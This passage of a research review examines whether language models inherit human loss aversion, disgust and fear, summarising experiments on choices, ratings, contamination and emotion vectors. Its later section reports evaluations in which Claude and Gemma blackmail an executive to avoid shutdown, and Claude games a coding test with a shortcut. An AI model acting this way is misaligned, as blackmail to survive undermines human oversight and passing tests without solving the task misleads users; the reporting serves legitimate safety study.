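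Evidence from human societies suggests that the endowment effect is partly cultural. Apicella and colleagues (2014) tested for it among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Those in isolated areas did not show the effect, while those with more exposure to markets did. This is evidence against the idea that the endowment effect is inborn, but weaker evidence against the idea that loss aversion is, because the two are only weakly correlated.

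McDermott, Fowler and Smirnov (2008) use a model of animals searching for food to explain why selection might favour such preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal needs 10 units of food to survive the night. One patch reliably yields 12 units, and a risky patch yields either 4 or 20 with equal probability. The reliable patch guarantees survival, while the risky one gives only an even chance of it. On a bad day, the reliable patch yields 8 units and the risky one yields 0 or 16 with equal probability. The animal will then die if it chooses the reliable patch, but still has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the risky one. Selection should therefore favour animals that avoid risk when the reliable option provides enough food and seek it when that option doesn't.

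The foraging model explains this switch better than it explains a constant λ of about 2. It implies strong caution only where a loss would push the animal below what it needs, which fits Zeif and Yechiam's finding that people are neutral about $6 and cautious about $100. This evidence makes an evolved origin plausible but does not establish it.

### Ten models choosing and rating

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested nine finished assistants and one base model. They ran each assistant 30 times, treating each run as a separate simulated participant in a decision-making study. In the choice task, the model picked between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, using amounts from £0.20 to £12. A third of the 90 choices set a gain against a loss, a third involved only gains and a third only losses. In the rating task, the model rated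 how winning or losing a given amount would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy).

The table shows the value of λ fitted to the choices. It also shows the fitted curve's rating for winning or losing £1 when the model rated each outcome in a separate prompt.

| Model | λ in choices | Winning £1 | Losing £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | +25 | −17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | +38 | −13 |
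| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | +28 | −21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | +22 | −23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | +25 | −8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | +48 | −30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | +14 | −13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | +18 | −15 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | +27 | −23 |

The highest λ, for Llama 4 Maverick, is not very reliable. The model took the gamble on 32 per cent of trials where gambling had the higher average payoff and on 23 per cent where it had the lower, and no statistical model based on money alone fitted its choices well. The other eight models have λ values from 0.88 to 1.19. With their fitted values, all eight would lean towards accepting an even chance to win £6 or lose £5.

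Five of the models chose almost entirely by average payoff, taking the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it was worth more than the sure amount and at most 10 per cent of the time when it was worth less. When the two were worth the same, most models preferred the sure amount. This apparent caution is weak evidence of a safeguard, because it does not lower the average payoff.

Marks and Vollberg compare these figures with human values of 2.25 and 1.96 and conclude that loss aversion in the models is weak or absent. That conclusion is well supported for the amounts they used. It is less certain that the models differ from people, because £12 is within the range where Zeif and Yechiam found people to be neutral too. Testing whether models become more cautious as the sums grow, as people seem to, would require much larger amounts.

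In the ratings, by contrast, eight of the nine assistants rated gains more strongly than equal losses, a pattern Marks and Vollberg call "silicon gain amplification". Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 or more at the top of the scale, but losses of that size only about halfway to the bottom. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated losses more strongly for amounts below about £2 and gains more strongly for larger amounts. People who did a similar task rated gains and losses about equally.

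All nine assistants also showed extreme diminishing sensitivity. The exponents of their rating curves ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. GPT-5 nano's exponent for gains was 0.16, so it would rate winning £10 only about 1.4 times as high as winning £1. With the human exponent of 0.88, which was estimated from people's choices, the rating would be 7.6 times as high.

Most of this disappeared when the models could compare outcomes. Marks and Vollberg tested GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 in two further conditions. When the model could see its own earlier ratings, the exponents rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. When it saw all the outcomes in one list, they rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, close to a straight line. In the list condition, GPT-5 nano no longer favoured gains, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. Often the line was nearly straight because the model used the amount as the rating. GPT-5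 nano did this in 25 of its 30 runs, rating a £12 win +12 and a £12 loss −12.

A rating that changes this much with the layout of the question is unlikely to reflect a fixed attitude to losses. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models put a valuation together when asked, and point out that people's preferences also depend on context. In people, though, comparing gains with losses tends to bring loss aversion out. Among the models, only Kimi K2.5's choices showed a hint of this, with λ rising from 1.07 for separate gambles to 1.28 for gambles in a list. (These figures come from a slightly different fit than the table.)

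A second study described the outcomes as movements in a stock price and produced the same pattern of ratings. The choices followed average payoff so strictly that only one condition allowed a usable estimate of λ, which was 1.007. Marks and Vollberg also tested whether a model's ratings predicted its choices better than the amounts of money did, and found no reliable evidence that they did. A model may write that a loss would feel terrible and still give it no more weight than an equal gain when choosing.

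The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, gives the most direct evidence on whether models inherit loss aversion from text. Its average rating was +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5. Since it had no post-training, the tilt towards gains probably comes at least partly from the pretraining text. Marks and Vollberg suggest a possible cause: positive words are more common than negative ones across languages, even though bad events usually affect people more than good ones. If that is the cause, the model inherited a feature of how people write rather than the human tendency to feel losses more than gains.

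They treat this result as preliminary. It comes from an earlier round with a prompt that did not state the odds, and the provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test. It also covers only ratings, which predicted choices poorly in the other models. The result therefore leaves open whether a base model's choices would show loss aversion.

### Why earlier studies found more of it

Some earlier studies found that models matched people more closely. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia et al., 2024) tested three commercial models and found risk aversion and loss aversion similar to people's, though the strength varied between models. *An analysis of AI decision under risk* (Payne, 2025) found that prospect theory often predicted how models handled risky decisions, and that the wording of the options mattered far more in military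 scenarios than in civilian ones.

Later results vary more. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that larger models fitted prospect theory better overall, but λ was above 1 in some models and below 1 in others. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a λ of about 1 under neutral conditions for the reasoning versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured a λ of 1.09 for ChatGPT-4o using coin tosses like the one at the start of this section.

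Part of the difference must lie in the models. A model that calculates the average payoff has little need for a remembered human pattern, and recent models are good at such arithmetic. But better arithmetic alone doesn't explain the results. GPT-4o mini, one of the older models that Marks and Vollberg tested, was bad at the arithmetic but not loss-averse. It took the gamble 54 per cent of the time even when the gamble was worth less than the sure amount, and it had the lowest λ of all the models.

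The wording of the prompt also affects measured loss aversion. A bare lottery encourages calculation, while a story about a general or a patient resembles text in which people agonise over losses. Other text in the prompt can also shift the answer. ChatGPT-4o's λ rose to 1.79 when Yechiam and Tarabeih had it answer on the basis of an abstract reporting strong loss aversion. The choice of statistical model adds noise too. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* found that prospect theory did not describe some language models' choices, so a λ fitted to those choices means little.

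The models had nothing at stake, which may partly explain why their results differed from people's. It can't be the whole explanation, because the students behind the figure of 2.25 had nothing at stake either. But the students had bank accounts and knew what it was like to lose money. For a model with no use for money, a λ of 1 is a sensible answer to a question about its own preferences. An agent that handles a user's savings is in a different position, because the losses would be real and would fall on the user.

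### Whether loss aversion would protect a user

Marks and Vollberg mention that the trading platform Robinhood now lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. A customer might hope that such an agent has inherited some human caution about losses, though whether that caution would help depends on the decision.

Loss aversion gives no protection when every option is a loss. Suppose an agent must choose between losing $50 for certain and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing. With α at 0.88, the certain loss has a value of −31.3 × λ and the gamble has a value of −28.8 × λ. The gamble has the higher value whatever λ is, because λ multiplies both sides. People tend to gamble when they face a sure loss, and Chen and colleagues cite studies of investors who are reluctant to sell at a loss and of homeowners who won't sell for less than they paid. An agent that inherited the whole human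 pattern might hold on to a falling share in the hope of breaking even.

The curves fitted to the nine assistants' choices all bend in the direction that produces such gambling. This is only weak evidence, because the curves were fitted to gambles that mix gains with losses. What counts as a loss also depends on the reference point, which a prompt can set. A user who writes "I'm down $5,000 and want to get back to where I started" has framed any gain under $5,000 as a loss.

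Loss aversion can also be expensive when bets are small and frequent. An agent with a λ of 1.96 that was offered the $6/$5 coin toss 100 times, and judged each toss separately, would refuse every time. Accepting all 100 tosses would earn $50 on average, with about an 18 per cent chance of losing money overall. Most users who could afford the possible losses would probably prefer that the agent accept.

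A fixed λ protects too little when the sums are large. An agent with a λ of 1.96 treats an even chance of winning $120,000 or losing $50,000 just like an even chance of winning $12 or losing $5, and accepts both. For someone whose life savings are $50,000, losing the first bet could be a disaster. Caution that grows as a loss approaches what they can't do without, as in the foraging model, would protect them. An agent could have that caution without any loss aversion of its own if it knew the user's circumstances and had a limit on how much it may lose.

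## Telling a tendency from repeated knowledge of the research

Kahneman and Tversky published their first gambles in 1979, and textbooks, lecture notes and blogs have repeated them since, usually with the results. A language model has probably seen many of these accounts. If it answers one of the gambles the way most people did, it may share the human tendency, or it may only be repeating what it has read. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training text contains a test or writing about its results.

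Contamination can affect any replication on a language model, because the model may have read about the original study in training. Many replications increase this risk by using the published questions. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) takes sixteen questions from the psychology literature, the first of which comes from Problems 11 and 12 on page 273 of Kahneman and Tversky's paper.

### Three sources of a human-like answer

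In the crudest case, the model has memorised the test item. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a simple check. If a model sees only "Jerica is" and continues with "twice Louis' age", the exact wording of a question in a well-known set of mathematics problems, it very likely trained on that question. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a small model almost completely forgot minor contamination during pretraining, so a few copies of an item may do little harm. But famous psychology questions are copied far more widely than that.

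A model may also know a finding without having memorised the test. *Machine Spirits* (2026) showed several models the instructions from a published experiment on how people forecast asset prices. Four of them, including o3 and GPT-5 Mini, named the paper and its authors. They also gave its main finding, that prices can form bubbles, though not on every attempt. None knew how large the bubbles had been. The price had peaked near 1,000, and the models mostly guessed between 100 and 300. A model with this knowledge can still behave as the finding describes, even though it can't recite the data.

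The remaining source is ordinary writing, such as diaries, complaints and business letters, and only a tendency learned there counts as transmission. The three sources predict different results when an experimenter changes the test:

| Source of the answer | Famous item | New content, recognisable experiment | New content, disguised experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised item | Human-like | Not human-like | Not human-like |
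| Known finding | Human-like | Human-like | Not human-like |
| Tendency from ordinary writing | Human-like | Human-like | Human-like |

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) varied tests, including Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge which of three lines is the same length as a fourth after hearing several of the experimenter's confederates give the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. Bose gave three open models either the lines or invented strings of symbols, and either named the experiment or called it a routine group task.

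When the prompt didn't mention Asch, the models almost never conformed. When it did, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, conformed 83 per cent of the time on the lines and 39 per cent on the symbols. It would write down the correct answer and then give the group's answer instead. Llama 3.3 70B conformed only when the prompt also described it as cooperative and fond of group harmony, and then it did so 46 per cent of the time on the lines and 4 per cent on the symbols. Llama's result looks like memory of one particular experiment, while gpt-oss-120B seems to have acted out a finding it knew. Another possible explanation for both results is that telling a model it is taking part in a replication of Asch amounts to asking it to behave like Asch's participants.

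### What models do with a description of human behaviour

If models reproduce findings described in their training text, research on human biases could be making them biased. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested a version of this idea by describing people's behaviour in the prompt and then asking the model to choose. They ran 100 separate sessions for each version of each study on both GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-72B.

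Their first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with a one-to-one exchange rate. In the prompt, they told the model that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a lottery that paid 10 coins of a randomly chosen currency and a fixed amount of one currency. When the fixed amount was also 10 coins, the model followed the human preference in 37.5 per cent of sessions, taking the fixed amount only when it was in the favoured currency. When the fixed amount was 5 coins, the model still followed the preference in 17 per cent of sessions, even though taking the fixed amount halved the payoff. The effect of the human preference was 0.61 standard deviations, although the figure given later in the paper is 0.82.

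In the second study, people were described as taking 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who simply wanted more coins would do the same, so the choice was not evidence that people liked either currency more. The models favoured Tenits anyway, with an effect of 0.72, and GPT-4o inferred a human preference for Tenits in every session. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical copying, which seems a little harsh because the prompt also stated that people "tend to treat them differently" and used the word "prefer". Many human readers might have drawn the same conclusion, but the study had no human comparison group.

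The third study tested loss aversion. The prompt described a fictitious experiment in which people accepted or rejected coin tosses that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. In one version most people rejected a toss with a $5 loss, and in the other most accepted even a $6 loss. The models were then offered the same tosses. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after the description of loss-averse people and about 0.93 after the description of people who sought gains. GPT-4o's λ changed less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made no significant difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying, but even a small sample is the best available guide for someone who has decided to follow other people and knows nothing else about them.

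The fourth study replaced the invented experiment with the abstracts of the three meta-analyses, which estimated human λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The models' λ followed the same order. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 with the highest estimate and 1.04 with the lowest, and it accepted about twice as many gambles with the lowest. Qwen's λ moved only from 1.17 to 1.05. With the full papers in the prompt, GPT-4o's λ ranged from 1.52 down to 1.08. The models copied the loss aversion even though the papers treat it as a bias.

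Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. Their fourth study is weak support for this, because the prompt told the model to answer "using *only* the information provided below". That information was a report of loss aversion, so a model that followed the instruction would almost inevitably make loss-averse choices. The effect also weakened in a follow-up where GPT-4o answered all the gambles together. There, the report changed its choices only when the gain and the loss were equal.

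### From the prompt to the training text

Because prompting does not change a model's parameters, these experiments show how a model responds to a description in its prompt, not how it would be affected by pretraining on the same description as one document among trillions of tokens.

Other experiments do show that training on descriptions can change behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes how Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements about fictional chatbots, such as that a chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When a prompt later addressed the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the prompt did not mention German and the model had trained on descriptions of the habit, not examples. According to *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Tice and colleagues found a similar effect in pretraining, where documents about well-behaved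 or badly behaved AI systems shifted a model's behaviour even after post-training.

Those documents described chatbots and AI systems, whereas the literature on loss aversion describes people. That literature would have the same effect only if a model treated itself as one of those people. The control group in Yechiam and Tarabeih's fourth study suggests that GPT-4o mostly does not. Its training data surely contained many statements that losses weigh about twice as much as gains, yet its λ was 1.09 when it was shown no abstract.

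### The same gamble in words and in symbols

For the study of risky decisions mentioned earlier, Payne wrote new scenarios to avoid contamination. Each offered a certain 0.5 points, an even chance of 1 point or a one-in-four chance of 2 points, so all three options had the same average payoff. One version of each scenario spoke of gains and the other of preventing losses. The five models' choices varied greatly with the story. As coach of a team in a championship game, they took the riskiest play 86 per cent of the time when behind and 1 per cent of the time when level. In a story about changing careers the effect reversed, and they chose the safe option more often when facing a loss (87 per cent) than when facing a gain (42 per cent). In a story about a company merger, there was almost no difference between the two versions.

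Payne argues that models reciting prospect theory would have gambled more in every loss version. This is a good argument against simple recitation, but it doesn't show that the models had a human bias, because the stories changed more than the wording. In the level game, a guaranteed half-point lead wins the title, while the riskiest play wins it only a quarter of the time. A team 15 points behind with two minutes left will lose whichever of the three plays it picks, so a bold choice does no harm. A coach with no bias could have made the same choices as the models.

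Payne then gave GPT-4o and o3 the options in bare mathematical notation, and the framing effect disappeared. Of 400 answers, 396 expressed no preference. When a second prompt forced the models to pick one option, they chose the certain one every time. Payne concludes that the bias is in the language of the scenarios and that the models reason perfectly without it.

But the notation included a line setting the value of any change equal to its size, V(Δ) = Δ. This is prospect theory's value function with λ and α both fixed at 1, which rules out loss aversion and makes indifference the right answer. A fairer comparison would have given the odds and amounts and left the model to value them. The unanimous choice of the certain option is also hard to interpret because that option was always listed first.

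### Questionnaires and response bias

Psychologists' questionnaires are even more widely available online than their gambles. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models' recall of four questionnaires, covering personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The models were poor at reproducing a questionnaire item from its number. Their attempts averaged 0.31 for similarity in meaning to the real item, about the same as a generic definition of the trait (0.32). GPT-5 scored 0.56 and filled in a missing keyword 79 per cent of the time.

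Nearly all the models could identify the trait each item measures, with an average accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1. When told to aim for a particular score, they missed by 0.45 points on average, and GPT-5 missed by 0.10. Random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. Han and colleagues call this strong contamination, but anyone who understands English can guess that an item about being reserved measures extraversion. The safer conclusion is that a model can identify what a questionnaire measures and could give whatever answer seems appropriate. Han and colleagues did not test whether models do this when nobody sets a target.

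A more basic problem is that the answers may have little to do with the questions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk tests to 56 finished assistants. Good questionnaires include pairs such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", where an anxious person agrees with one and disagrees with the other. A respondent who tends to agree with everything agrees with both. If F is the average answer to items of the first kind, R the average for the second kind and m the midpoint of the scale, then:

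trait = m + (F − R)/2

response bias = (F + R)/2 − m

On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, a worrier who averages 4 on items like "I worry about things" and 2 on items worded the opposite way has a trait score of 4 and no response bias. A model that answers 4 to every item has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. A test made only of items like "I worry about things" would give both a 4.

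Across the five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. The bias was larger still on the risk tests. Some of these were choices between gambles, where the bias can be a preference for whichever option is labelled B. Commercial models were less biased than open ones but still much more biased than the average person.

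This matters for loss aversion because in many tests, including Yechiam and Tarabeih's, the model has to accept or reject a gamble. A model with a habit of answering "reject" would look loss-averse. Wording half the questions so that "yes" means turning the gamble down would separate the habit from loss aversion.

Some researchers still defend the profiles. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and English, and the answers were consistent enough to identify which model had given them. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports coherent and fairly stable profiles. But Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are stable too, so consistent answers don't establish that a model has the disposition being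 measured. Their percentages, however, measure differences between models, so a tendency that all models shared equally would not show up in them. They warn against concluding that models have no dispositions.

### Better tests and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to test models on new items, which deals with memorised wording but doesn't stop a model from acting out a finding. Bose tested framing, the tendency to prefer a sure option when a choice is worded as gains and a gamble when it is worded as losses. When the experiment was named, gpt-oss-120B showed a gap between the two wordings of 62 percentage points on the textbook story and 79 on an invented one. New content can also change the task. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just heard, even an irrelevant one, and the model's estimates of invented quantities moved almost all the way to it. But the model had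 no other information, so using the number was arguably sensible. New items also stop being new once someone publishes them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) adds that if a model matches people on scenarios from its training text, researchers can't assume that it will match them equally well on others.

Disguising the experiment is a stronger remedy. When Bose left out the name, the framing gap fell to 2 points. This doesn't prove that the model had been imitating the published result, because it chose the sure option nearly every time under both wordings, which left no room for a gap. The result for sunk cost, the habit of continuing a failing project because of money already spent, was clearer. Sunk cost is about as famous as framing, but the model showed essentially none of it with or without the name, so a model doesn't always imitate a well-known finding.

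Confirming that a disguise has worked is also difficult. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of illusions about time, searched 1,000 of one model's written reasoning steps and found references to psychological research in 386. The model made the same choice about as often with these references as without them, so the researchers could not tell whether it was recalling the research or had a habit of sounding scientific. Even with Payne's bare notation, o3 once mentioned prospect theory.

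Real consequences would help because the model would then lose something by reciting a finding. In Yechiam and Tarabeih's currency study, even a hypothetical price cut the copying by more than half. But the model has to believe the consequences are real. Bose cites research in which reasoning models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the situation as unreal. A cautious model might likewise drop its caution if it thought it was playing a game.

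Testing base models removes the influence of raters and company policy, and Meyer and colleagues name it as a next step. But a base model was trained on the same psychology papers as the assistant built on it. A few developers have avoided this problem by training only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Its training text could include the proverb that a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush, but not the work of Kahneman and Tversky. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1930 is not a substitute, because later knowledge still affects its answers.

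Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to talk to either Talkie or a modern model, to see whether Talkie would change their views of the past more. They did not test Talkie's own biases. A test of those biases would have to guard against modern text in the training data, which the checks in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) could not fully rule out. It should also use the base version, because the Talkie team admits that feedback from modern AI "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically" (quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about language models). If the base version continued stories about wagers and bad harvests with a human-like reluctance to risk losses, the psychology literature could hardly be the source. If it didn't, the reason might only be that a small model trained on scanned books is bad at following the stakes.

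## Disgust and fear as sources of caution

Disgust makes people pull back from rotten food, faeces and open sores, and from anything that has touched them. It has no standard measure like λ for loss aversion, but the case that disgust evolved is stronger than the case that loss aversion did, because infection threatens other animals too and many of them avoid its sources.

### A defence against infection

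Curtis, de Barra and Aunger (2011), in *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour*, describe disgust as an evolved system that protects organisms from infection. Earlier accounts treated it mainly as a guard against eating harmful things. *Visually Activating Pathogen Disgust* credits Curtis and her colleagues with extending the idea to infection in general, since many diseases spread by contact. Consistent with this account, faeces, blood, semen and saliva can all carry disease, and people everywhere find them disgusting, according to *Avoidance of biological contaminants through sight, smell and touch in chimpanzees*. Avoiding them is a first line of defence, because the immune system can act only once an infection has begun.

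The psychologist Mark Schaller calls this first line of defence the behavioural immune system. It follows the smoke detector principle of tolerating false alarms, because missing a source of infection is usually worse than avoiding something harmless. *Pathogen Threat and In-group Cooperation* describes a system so sensitive that people also react to old age, obesity, facial birthmarks and disabilities, none of which is contagious. Much of the harm from these false alarms falls on the people who are avoided. Tybur and Lieberman, among others, have argued that the reaction also varies with how vulnerable to infection a person feels.

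Much disgust is learned, and Curtis and her colleagues list three ways this happens. People can go off a food if they get sick after eating it, which is known as the Garcia effect. A neutral thing can become unpleasant by repeatedly appearing with something unpleasant. And under the law of contagion, whatever touches a disgusting thing becomes disgusting too. People also copy the hygiene of those around them, and cultures extend it into rules about purity and manners. A language model never eats or falls ill, so it can encounter the Garcia effect only as a description, whereas rules about purity are already expressed in words.

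### Knowing, condemning and avoiding

People also call cheats and liars disgusting, although *Evaluating the Presence of Disgust in Animals* notes that cheating has no obvious link to disease. The evidence is weak for some psychologists' conclusion that disgust makes moral judgement harsher even when its source is irrelevant, such as a bad smell in the room. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin found a small overall effect, which was not significantly different from zero after a correction for unpublished null results.

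Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences while holding a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. The ice water led to the harshest judgements, so general discomfort may explain some of what earlier researchers attributed to disgust. In a second experiment, the imitation vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for violations of purity than for other offences. Disgust may therefore affect a narrow class of judgements, though even that is disputed. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* suggests that researchers may agree on little more than that people use the language of disgust about some moral violations and sometimes feel disgusted by them. That language matters most for a model trained on text, and people use it about fraud as well as mould.

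Knowing that something is contaminated, judging it wrong and avoiding it are separate things. In an experiment from the 1980s, the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues dipped a dead, sterilised cockroach into a glass of juice. People's liking for the juice fell sharply, although they knew the insect was sterile and had no reason to think that drinking the juice was dangerous or wrong.

A model can probably explain that the juice is safe, and can describe how people react to it, because textbooks describe the experiment. Neither answer shows avoidance, which would require the model to give something up to stay away from a thing it had correctly identified as harmless.

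### Purity and disgust in models' moral judgements

Models acquire a concept of purity in pretraining. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with the assistants built on them. They used a theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which covers purity. For each concern, they ran about 200 short scenarios through the model, averaged its internal activity and subtracted the average for other scenarios to get a vector, or direction in that activity.

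The researchers then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven base models and for all five concerns, a relevant post scored higher than a comparison post more than 55 per cent of the time, a low threshold given that chance would give 50. Post-training had no consistent effect. For sanctity, it made the distinction clearer in Mistral 7B but less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, the base model in which it had been clearest. Steering along the vectors moved answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected direction in 68 of 70 cases. So the models have a concept of purity that affects their moral answers, but a questionnaire can't show whether they avoid anything.

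Emotional wording also changes models' judgements. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took accounts of debatable conduct, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one, and added an emotion, as in "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable the conduct was on a scale from 1 to 7. Disgust and anger lowered the ratings. Compassion raised them, and so did remorse, presumably because regret counts in a wrongdoer's favour. Qwen-3-8B's ratings changed most, by an average of +1.21 for positive emotions and −1.15 for negative ones, while GPT-5.1's changed by only +0.12 and −0.24.

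Four people who rated 100 of the same situations did not follow this pattern. Their ratings rose by 0.20 with positive emotions and by 0.25 with negative ones, though most of the 0.25 increase comes from one person, and four people are a very small sample. The emotion in these accounts also belongs to the person who acts, so it is evidence about that person's character, unlike the disgust a judge feels because of a bad smell nearby.

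Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, ran a test closer to the experiments on incidental disgust. They put an unrelated story or picture, such as a story about a foul smell or a photograph of garbage, before a moral question. After an unpleasant story, models generally became less likely to choose the moral action themselves and more likely to call other people's conduct wrong. In clear-cut cases, the probability that Llama 3.2 3B chose the moral action fell by 30 percentage points compared with no story. Most of that drop came from adding any story, since no model's probability fell by more than about 9 points compared with a neutral story.

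The unpleasantness itself mattered more when models judged others. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one raised by 53 percentage points the probability that Gemma 3 4B would call an action wrong. Effects were smaller in GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effects.

Some small models therefore show a strong form of an effect that Landy and Goodwin could hardly find in people, though the comparison is loose because not all of the unpleasant stories were disgusting. A model that had copied how people actually judge should barely react to a bad smell, so these results fit better with models having learned how writers associate foul things with foul deeds. The unpleasant stories also did not make the models more careful, since the models' own choices got worse.

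### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to a mechanism in Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "afraid" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, 12 on each of 100 topics. They recorded the model's internal activity on each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been clear. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activity across its stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed the patterns that varied most in emotionally neutral text.

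The vectors responded to suitable passages in other documents, but the vocabulary of those passages could explain this. A better test changed only the dose in a prompt where a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and asks for help getting more. The dose was either 1,000 milligrams or 8,000, which is life-threatening. The two prompts produced no systematic difference in the model's early layers, the first steps of its computation. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, although the user sounded equally cheerful in both prompts.

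The signal therefore varied with the danger rather than the user's mood. This partly meets the requirement that an inherited safeguard respond to the right features of a situation, but it doesn't show that the response extends to unfamiliar dangers, because warnings about paracetamol overdoses are common in text.

The vectors also affect which activities Claude chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo score, a type of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers then added an emotion vector while the model processed half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude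 had chosen half the time over another would now be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15 per cent with the "hostile" one. However, Claude chose only between descriptions and did not have to carry out any of the activities.

### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Terror at an overdose favours caution, but desperation often works against it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude plays an AI assistant that faces shutdown and has learned that an executive is having an affair. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that Claude used blackmail 22 per cent of the time without steering. Steering it towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering it the other way lowered the rate to zero.

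*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, found much smaller effects. The model resorted to blackmail in 86 per cent of unsteered runs, 89 per cent with added desperation, 82 per cent with added calm and 91 per cent with calm subtracted. These differences are in the same direction as Anthropic's, but with 100 runs per condition, even the gap between 82 and 91 per cent could be chance. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase.

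Desperation had a similar effect on programming, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an unrealistically tight time limit. As its attempts failed, the "desperate" vector became more active. Claude eventually noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and used a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Cheating became more common with steering towards desperation and less common with steering towards calm.

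Models could plausibly learn these motives from text, along with caution. As with the icy path, text may also exaggerate how reckless desperation makes people, because writers have more reason to write about a desperate person who does something drastic than one who sits at home. An agent that keeps failing at a task is in a situation where many human characters become desperate.

Post-training changes how active the vectors are, but it doesn't necessarily make the model more careful. According to the newsletter SavvyMonk, it moved Claude towards "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and away from "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". These are traits of a quieter character, but Claude still used blackmail in more than a fifth of unsteered runs.

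Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude has emotions even in a functional sense. In their view, an emotion involves both interpreting a situation and reorganising how a person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows people's attention to the threat and speeds up their decisions for as long as it lasts. They accept that Claude's emotion vectors play some part in interpreting a situation, but argue that the vectors only shift the model's output, as any other context would. They also point out that brain imaging has not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion, whereas Claude has a fixed vector for each.

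They infer that Claude's attention does not narrow from the fixed structure of the network, and they report no measurement of it. The weight a model gives to each earlier word changes with the text, so researchers could test whether desperation narrows the model's attention.

A more serious problem is that Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state in Claude's activity. The emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current phrase. Claude can look back at an earlier warning in the text, but it has no known equivalent of a fear that keeps a person alert for the next hour.

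### Fear, disgust and money

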